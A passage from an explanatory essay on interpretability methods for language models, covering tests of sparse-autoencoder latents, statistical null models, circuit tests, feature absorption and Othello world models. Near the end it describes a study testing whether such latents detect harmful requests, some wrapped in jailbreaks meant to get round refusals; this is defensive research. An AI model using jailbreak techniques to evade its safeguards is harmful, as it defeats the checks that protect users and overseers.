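Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text that Gemini wrote as non-reasoning includes the line "I need to formulate a structured approach" to critiquing a novel, and then sets out the steps. Many people would call that planning, which is a kind of reasoning. Conversely, a paraphrase can lose the reasoning it was meant to keep. In one case, a passage in which the model deliberated over how to answer a question about current AI research became a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A real reasoning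 feature might correctly be inactive on that paraphrase, since the deliberation is gone. Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the texts and gave the final verdicts, so the procedure had no independent check for such cases.

A determined search for counterexamples shows that a latent can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it fails on ordinary text. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts of each kind per latent and needed only three successes of each. Few detectors of any abstract property would pass that test. The study also lacks a positive control. The score of zero out of 248 would be much more informative if a latent with an uncontroversial meaning had passed the same procedure.

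The method of choosing candidates also limits the conclusion. Written-out reasoning differs from web text in tone, subject and layout too, so ranking latents by the contrast between the two favours those that respond to several differences at once. A latent for one particular step, such as noticing a contradiction, would be inactive in most 64-token passages of reasoning and might not reach the top 100.

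The work that prompted the test included *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, by Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, who had also trained the SAE that Ma and colleagues used for the DeepSeek model. But they had picked out their own reasoning latents with a different measure, ReasonScore, which favours latents that are more active on words associated with reasoning than on other tokens. The test therefore did not directly assess the latents they had named. Those latents would probably have done badly at the insertion stage, because ReasonScore selects for sensitivity to particular words.

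The best evidence for those latents comes from amplifying them. Galichin and colleagues report that this raised benchmark scores by 2.2 percent and made the reasoning 20.5 percent longer. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, reports that copying a small set of latents from a run with written-out reasoning into one without it raised the probability of the answer. These results are evidence that the latents affect the output, but they don't establish what the latents represent. As Ma and colleagues point out, amplifying a latent for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has written "wait" tends to check its work. The latent can therefore cause the checking without representing it.

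Choosing latents by the words they are associated with is also a poor way to find ones that control reasoning. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that only 33 percent of the latents picked by ReasonScore in one model could steer its reasoning strategy, compared with 61 percent of those picked by their effect on the model's output. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes ReasonScore as "providing direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms", which is a stronger claim than a selection rule based on vocabulary can support.

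### Reasoning spread over many latents

Ma and colleagues tested latents one at a time, and they acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many of them. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) offers some support for this. In a small reasoning model, the SAE directions associated with reflection and backtracking clustered together and were easier to distinguish from other behaviour than from each other. This would fit equally well with a family of latents that jointly represent the model reconsidering its work, or with a family of latents for the phrases that people and models use when they reconsider. Only tests with those phrases removed could distinguish the two explanations.

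If the information were spread over the latents of an ordinary SAE, a classifier that saw all of them should recover it. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) tested this by giving a classifier either the latents at the last token of each reasoning step or a combination of the latents from all the step's tokens. For most properties of a step, the classifier did about as well as simple statistical guesses. An SAE trained on whole steps did much better, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from reading the text one token at a time. A change of plan, unlike the single token "wait", unfolds over a sentence or more.

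In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed up this idea in the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. Then they chose one latent for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and fixed its threshold before testing it on new passages. To illustrate the goal, they contrast "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without the word "wait", with "Please wait by the entrance", which uses the word in its ordinary sense.

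On ordinary reasoning passages, one of the token-level SAEs detected the most cases, so a conventional test would have ranked it first. When the researchers removed the cue words but kept the reasoning, the passage-level latent for backtracking still detected 66 percent of cases, while the token-level latents detected under 5 percent. The passage-level latents also mostly did not activate on texts with the cue words but no reasoning.

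This weakens any general claim that single latents can't track reasoning, though it leaves the finding about token-level SAEs intact. The result comes from one layer of one model, and Wang and colleagues were testing their own method. Backtracking is also the case they single out from the five. Even there, the latent missed a third of the passages, so anyone who used it and found nothing might have missed backtracking that was present.

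## Would the same search succeed in a network with no such mechanism?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis of the scan found parts of the fish's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions. Within months the result was so well known that Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) recommended it to people outside neuroscience.

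The false positives came from the number of tests. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) puts the number of voxels in a typical scan at 130,000, which makes a false positive almost certain. Statisticians had known for decades how to correct for this problem, called multiple comparisons, but many brain researchers didn't bother, and the salmon study was meant to embarrass them.

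Searching an SAE for a feature involves the same kind of arithmetic. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 latents, none of which is related to refusals, and a researcher tests each for a difference between the declined and the answered questions. About 73,728 × 0.05, or 3,700, will pass. Someone who reads 3,700 latents will probably find one whose top passages mention medicine.

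In practice there will be fewer false hits, because most latents are inactive on any given text, and a latent that never activates can't differ between the two groups. However, the search can still appear to succeed with only one false hit.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 73,728 latents the threshold becomes 0.05/73,728, or about 0.0000007, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 percent. It also excludes many real but modest differences.

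The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient because it allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the results that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × *k*/73,728, where *k* is its place in the order. The latent with that p-value and all those before it pass. For 100 latents to pass, the hundredth p-value must be at most about 0.00007.

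Exploring on half of the questions and confirming on the other half, as described earlier, also guards against chance hits. If only the best latent is tested on the second half, the ordinary threshold applies. If all 3,700 chance hits were tested there, about 185 would pass again. Fresh data also give a fairer estimate of how well the latent works, because the best of thousands of candidates usually owes part of its first score to luck.

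None of this casts doubt on the latent from the paracetamol check, which was active on 37 of the 40 declined questions and 4 of the 40 answered ones. A latent unrelated to refusals but active on 41 of the 80 questions would split them that unevenly about once in 100 trillion tries. Even multiplied by 73,728, that probability is less than one in a billion.

However, these corrections only protect against luck. A latent for the word "milligrams" could pass them all and might also appear in an untrained network.

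### Running the search on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment on an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then looked for correlations between the reviewer's opinion and the directions in which the activations varied most. Some of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the opinion better than chance.

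The correlations are easier to dismiss, since the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons and did not expect them to survive it. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, but the words in each sentence can explain it. A random network still gives every word its own fixed list of numbers, so the average over a sentence depends on which words the sentence contains. A probe can then learn that sentences containing the numbers for "dreadful" tend to be unfavourable.

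It is therefore not enough for a probe to beat guessing. It should also beat the same kind of probe on networks that lack the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis on *B* null models and calculating

p = (1 + number of null models scoring at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

With 19 null models, if none scores as high as the real network, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If two do, p is 3/20, or 0.15. We add 1 because the real network counts as one of the 20 in the ranking. If it were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to land in any of the 20 places, so it would come first one time in 20. With 19 null models, p can therefore never be below 0.05, however high the real network scores. With 100, the smallest possible value is about 0.0099.

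A researcher who chose the best of 73,728 latents in the real network should run the same search on each random network used as a null model, and compare the real network's best latent with the best from each. This accounts for the multiple comparisons, because each random network has just as many latents that could score well by chance. Testing every latent separately with a Bonferroni correction would take almost 1.5 million null models.

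*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to the trained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks, though the later layers showed an upward trend. When the probes labelled each word's part of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks.

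Favourable and unfavourable reviews use different words, so a random network already does well and a trained one has little room to do better. A small difference between their scores therefore doesn't mean that BERT fails to represent sentiment. That difference is still the right measure of what training added, and comparing a probe with guessing doesn't show it.

### What each null model can rule out

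A "random" network can mean several things, and each kind of null model removes something different from the original network. A good null model removes only the mechanism proposed in the explanation.

| Null model | What it keeps | What cannot account for a result that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | The words in the input, passed through an untrained network |
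| Random layers with trained word vectors | Also what the model learned about individual words | Knowledge of individual words |
| One reinitialised block of layers | Everything the model learned outside that block | The rest of the network alone |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Earlier stages of training |
| Randomly rotated activations | All the distances and angles between activations | The overall geometry, without regard to particular axes |
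| Shuffled labels | The real activations | A lucky match between labels and inputs |

Researchers had previously found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which suggested that such models build something like a map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test of this kind on the small model Pythia-160m. Probes on the word vectors, before the first layer, reached an R² of about 0.45. After the vectors had passed through random layers, probes at the last layer still reached about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random ones, so training had added some geographic information there. But a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the layers with a map that was largely in the word vectors already.

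For the paracetamol refusals, a partly trained checkpoint might be the most informative null model, because developers usually train a chat model to decline requests only after it has learned to write. If the "medical danger" latent separates the two groups equally well in a checkpoint that answers every dosage question, refusal training did not create the feature. That training could still have taught the model to use the feature when refusing.

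Rotation is a useful null for a claim about one particular neuron because it destroys any special role that single neurons have. It doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its boundary to match and score exactly the same.

Many of these comparisons take little compute. Rotating the activations or reinitialising one block takes at most one run of the model per null. SAEs take more, because a separate one has to be trained for each random network.

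### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained those SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each. One was the trained model. In another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A third had random weights but kept the trained word vectors, and a fourth was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

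To score each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen latents, using text that activated them. The language model then looked at passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether those tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model they tested, the trained and random versions got similar scores, while the noise control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

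Random networks can produce interpretable latents because text is already made of distinct parts. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, one for each thing present in the input, then multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an SAE can pick out just as well. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

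The latents differed even where their scores were similar. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while in the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. A random network can still produce latents with excellent scores, because a latent that is active only on "milligrams" is easy to describe.

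### SAEs with random parts

Another approach leaves the language model alone and randomises the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this after first testing SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. (Galichin and Dontsov, who worked on the study, had also proposed the "reasoning" latents discussed earlier.)

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, at varying strengths. They made the task easier for the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the R² of the SAE's copy of the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine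 similarity above 0.8.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. BatchTopK, one of the other three designs, recovered only 3 of 3,200 features while explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

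TopK's near-perfect score shows that the task was possible. The other designs found a different set of directions that reconstructed the data fairly well, so anyone who judged them by reconstruction would have thought they were working.

Real activations don't come with a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They made three kinds of baseline:

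- A frozen decoder, in which the directions are random and never change.
- A frozen encoder, in which the patterns that activate each latent are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the open model Gemma 2 2B, and compared them on the usual measures. To test interpretability, they had a language model predict from a latent's description which passages would activate it. The probing test measured how well the single best latent could identify a property of a text, such as its language or the profession it described. The editing test checked whether changing some latents could make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying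 that Parisians speak French.

The headline figures are strikingly close. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures take whichever baseline did best on each measure. No single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout, as the full results for the BatchTopK design show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
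|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across 30 comparisons on three layers of two models, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times. In a later layer of Gemma, the best baseline trailed the trained SAE by 0.05 to 0.08 on probing. Training therefore usually helps, but by much less than one would expect if these scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's features.

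The probing scores are good partly because the test keeps the best of tens of thousands of latents, some of which will line up with almost any property by chance. Editing has similar freedom, because it uses training to choose which latents to change.

The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on editing, is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent could almost never point exactly along a given true feature, but it could still align substantially with one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68, a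 result that is harder to attribute to what the directions had learned.

One of the paper's inferences seems too strong. Because the frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained version on real activations, the paper concludes that TopK's success on artificial data was a product of the simplified setting. That may be true, but if these scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

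A later audit by Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, helps to interpret the small gaps. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. For probing with one latent it is 0.035, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is within the noise of a single run. For interpretability it is 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. (The thresholds come from a different SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged their probing scores over three training runs, so this is only a rough guide.)

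Chanin also tested the benchmarks on artificial data with known features. Probing scores tended to rise with SAE quality. But when probes used 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs can therefore get the same score but differ a lot in how well their latents match the true features. A newer version of the probing benchmark, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, can reliably detect differences as small as 0.004 when probes use one latent. It would be a better test of whether the frozen baselines perform as well as trained SAEs.

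Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. Chanin's findings support that reading.

### Random circuits

For a circuit, the natural comparison is with other parts of the same trained network. A large enough piece of a network may reproduce a behaviour only because it contains most of the network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Two had been written into a network by hand, so the right answer was known. The other four came from trained models. One, in GPT-2, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Another predicts a later end year for a war that began in 1973.

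Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter.

A test of minimality needs its own null, because removing any connection changes the output a little. To estimate this change for an irrelevant connection, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing connections from them. They count a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing one from a random path, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

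The two artificial circuits passed all three tests. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The two GPT-2 circuits failed all three. About half of the connections in the circuit for years, and a fifth of those in the circuit for names, could be removed without much effect on how well each circuit reproduced the model.

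Two more lenient tests compare the circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the network. This is a strong result, since a random circuit of that size will still usually lack something essential. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random connections from elsewhere in the network. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

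Oddly, however, when the researchers removed connections by substituting activations from a similar sentence, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero. The amount of damage evidently depends on the removal method, so it isn't enough on its own to establish whether a circuit is the right one.

Even if a circuit easily beats random ones, other circuits may do equally well. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does one containing only B, so comparing them with random circuits can't distinguish them. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only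 B. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that mentions only A.

### What a random baseline shows about one feature

Most of these results are averages over many latents, which can hide exceptions. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it. A random network has no reason to connect these, so finding many tidy latents in random networks casts little doubt on this one. It casts much more doubt on a latent supported only by a tidy description and a good score. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that their result does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features.

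If a feature is just as easy to find in random networks, finding it is no evidence that the model learned to represent it. The model may still use it, though. Suppose the rival explanation of the paracetamol refusals is correct, and the model declines because a drug name appears next to the word "milligrams". Both are in the text, so a random network would carry the same information. The feature would then be no easier to find in the model than in a random network, even though it causes the refusals.

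The comparison is more informative on inputs where the words don't reveal the answer. On the original 80 questions, the best latent in a random network might do nearly as well as the "medical danger" latent by responding to "milligrams". The question about going to sleep after hitting one's head contains no such clue, and the one about the museum's 500-milligram tablet contains a misleading one. If the researchers ran the trained model and 19 random copies on 80 questions like those, the random copies should do much worse. If they did, and a trained latent still separated the risky questions from the harmless ones, the words alone could not explain the separation.

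## What follows when the predicted feature is not found?

Suppose that in the paracetamol check, the detector reports medical danger on only 6 of the 40 declined questions, and the researchers had planned to count anything under 30 against the explanation. The explanation may be false, and the model may decline for some other reason, but the same count could arise in three other ways. The detector may miss a feature that is there. The researchers may have looked at the wrong layer or token, or defined the property differently from the way the model represents it. Or the questions, as the researchers presented them, may not have activated the feature.

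| Reading of the result | Test | Outcome that supports this reading |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs never called the feature up | Check that the model declines in the same run that supplies the activations | The model answers the questions |
| The detector misses the feature | Try another kind of detector on the same activations | A probe reports danger where a latent was inactive |
| The search used the wrong layer, position or variable | Train detectors at other places, and for other definitions of risk, then confirm on new data | One of them finds the feature on most declined questions and few answered ones |
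| The explanation is false | Once the other readings have failed, run detectors for the rival explanations | A detector for a drug name next to "milligrams" separates the two groups |

It makes sense to check the inputs first, because doing so takes very little effort. For example, users may have seen the refusals in an app whose system prompt says that many users are teenagers, while the researchers gave the model only the questions. If the model answers those questions, there is no refusal to explain, so the missing feature is not evidence against the explanation. If it still refuses, the difference in inputs doesn't account for the missing feature, because the explanation requires the feature to be active whenever the model refuses.

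Shortening a text can have the same effect as leaving out the instructions. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took passages that activated a latent and kept only the activating token and ten tokens on each side. Many latents no longer activated on the shortened passages.

An explanation can also be only partly false. If the feature really is active on six declined questions and absent from the rest, it might still explain those six. That would be a new, narrower claim, and like the aspirin exception, it would need new data.

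### How a "starts with S" latent misses "short"

The plan's positive control used 40 plainly risky requests, such as one about mixing alcohol with a sedative. A detector that passes can find medical danger in requests like those, but it may still miss the danger in questions about paracetamol, especially if the detector is an SAE latent.

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found out why by studying spelling. They gave language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, a few worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then a new word to complete in the same way. A model that answers correctly must have the letter available somewhere, so researchers know what the detector should detect. They also trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the activations at the word's token.

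In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it activated on with the share of its activations that were on S-words, was 0.81 out of 1. In a sample prompt, it was active on every word beginning with S except "short". Yet the probe classified "short" correctly, and the model could spell it.

A different latent, 1085, was active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as 6510 usually was on S-words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers ablated latent 1085, the model's preference for the letter S over other letters fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction,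 ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the feature was present on "short" and the model was using it, even though the latent that seemed to represent it was inactive.

Chanin and colleagues call this **feature absorption**, and it follows from the way SAEs are trained:

1. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activations contain both a "short" direction and a "starts with S" direction.
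2. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct the activations.
3. If the "short" latent's direction also includes "starts with S", that latent can reconstruct the activations alone, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive.
4. Training penalises activity, so it favours the version with one active latent.

If the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2. A single latent that points diagonally between them gives the same reconstruction with an activity of √2, or about 1.41.

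Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 became inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the directions of both features. The latents for the other two features did not change.

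A "paracetamol dose" latent could absorb "medical danger" in the same way, if the model treats every question about paracetamol doses as dangerous. The "medical danger" latent would then pass the positive control on sedatives but stay inactive on those questions. Researchers can check for this by looking at which latents are active on the missed questions, and whether any of their directions overlap with a danger probe's direction. If one does, researchers can repeat the test used on "short" by ablating that latent with and without the overlapping part.

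Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma models. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the expected latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) broadened the measure to include partial absorption and absorption by several latents, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption became worse in six designs. It rose only slightly in the seventh, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of breadth at once. With most designs, therefore, switching to a larger dictionary after failing to find a latent makes this kind of miss more likely.

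A latent can also stop working because the model has changed. Developers often prune a model, setting many of its weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) applied existing SAEs, without retraining them, to pruned models. The SAEs degraded most in the middle layers, and most under the simplest pruning method, which removes the smallest weights regardless of how active their inputs are. They point out that 5 percent of latents can behave wrongly even when the overall reconstruction score is 0.99. A positive control therefore has to run on the same version of the model that produced the refusals.

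### How often latents miss

Absorption is one cause of misses. Tian and colleagues measured how often latents miss for any reason. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new passages of the same kind. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. They deliberately gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of the latent. In early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

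A low score could mean that the latent is unreliable or that the new passages were poor imitations. To distinguish these, people compared 102 passages with examples that had activated the same latent, without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent, the raters called 79 percent "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They called 83 percent of the 24 real activating passages indistinguishable. They rated all 16 passages written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't approving everything. The study was small and one of its authors helped with the ratings, but the result suggests that poor imitation doesn't explain most of the failures.

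Most latents did well, but in an SAE with about a million latents, the researchers found 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, and 82 of these had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A danger latent with a sensitivity of 0.2 would activate on about 8 of the 40 declined questions even if danger were present on all of them, which is close to the result that seemed to refute the explanation. A reader could not tell from the latent's clear description that its sensitivity was this low.

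Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Average sensitivity also fell with width in all seven designs from SAEBench, including Matryoshka. These averages may be too high, because the researchers excluded rare latents and those that failed on their own shortened examples. These exclusions removed 51 percent of the latents from the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79 percent from the million-latent ones.

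Another cause, in TopK SAEs, is that the SAE scores every latent and keeps only the *k* highest, so a latent can drop out when others overtake it, even if its own score has hardly changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and raised *k* from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare latents (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs) fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For latents active on at least half of inputs, it fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

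The researchers then trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*. On average, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made almost no difference. The latents that dropped out were mostly those that had barely been selected. Among those closest to the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest from it. For example, one latent ranked 128th on the original sentence, just inside the limit, and 155th on a paraphrase.

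This is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width but rose when more latents were active. The two studies used different texts, and Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before measuring. Raising *k* also changes how often each latent is active, and so which ones count as rare. The effect of *k* also seems to vary with dictionary size. With the largest dictionary, the average over all three values of *k* was 0.570, slightly below the 0.585 that a larger set of training runs gave for *k* = 128 alone, so a steep fall is unlikely at that size. In Gemma 2 9B, where *k* stayed at 64, quadrupling the dictionary size lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.672 to 0.647.

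The finding about the cutoff suggests checking a latent's score and rank in a TopK SAE, as well as whether it was selected. If the "medical danger" latent comes just below the cutoff on most of the declined questions, the detector has probably missed the feature. Huang and colleagues also tried to prevent such misses by training the SAE to keep latents ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts, but it didn't help in Gemma.

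### Black and white, or mine and yours?

A detector can work perfectly and still find nothing because it is built to detect the wrong variable. A well-known example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million games. They didn't give it the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. One explanation is that it keeps track of the board internally.

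That explanation predicts that the activations contain the state of each square. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a square was black, white or empty. Some probes were linear. Others had two layers, which allowed them to combine information in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
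|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on 20 million games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on the random one, so Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. Anyone who had tried only linear probes might have rejected the explanation altogether. But the two-layer probes were almost always right on the trained network and barely better than linear ones on the random network, so they can't have worked out the board from the moves by themselves. Li and colleagues also altered the activations until a probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour, and found that this let them control which moves the network predicted.

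Nanda and colleagues found a linear form a year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. This makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves, because labelling the squares this way lets the same rules apply on every turn.

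The first linear probes failed because a disc's colour is the product of two quantities, and a linear probe can add them in any proportions but can't multiply them. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *p* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Whether the disc is "mine" is then *m* = *c* × *p*, and the colour is *c* = *m* × *p*. Since the players alternate, "mine" means black on about half of the turns and white on the other half, so *m* alone gives almost no information about colour. A two-layer probe can approximate the product of *m* and *p*.

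Linear probes could still recognise empty squares, which are the same under both descriptions. On average about 53 percent of the squares are occupied, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 26 percent of the time, which is nearly the error rate on the random network. However, a linear probe trained only on Black's turns should have been able to identify colour, and one trained only on White's turns should have pointed in the opposite direction.

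The result does not seem to be limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

The model that declines paracetamol questions might likewise represent how dangerous a question is given who is asking. The same question could count as risky from a worried teenager and safe from a nurse. A probe trained on doctors' ratings of the question alone would then do badly, even though the model represents danger along a single direction.

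The right variable can also be at a different token. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because the model had by then moved information about the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer. Removing latents at the word therefore had little effect in later layers. A search over layers, tokens and definitions of the variable belongs in the exploratory half of the data.

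### Google DeepMind's negative result

Other teams may repeat a failed search if nobody publishes it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a detailed account of one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B.

The requests were deliberately tricky. Some were harmful but came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding instruction. The researchers trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks, tested them on others, and scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a harmful request above a harmless one.

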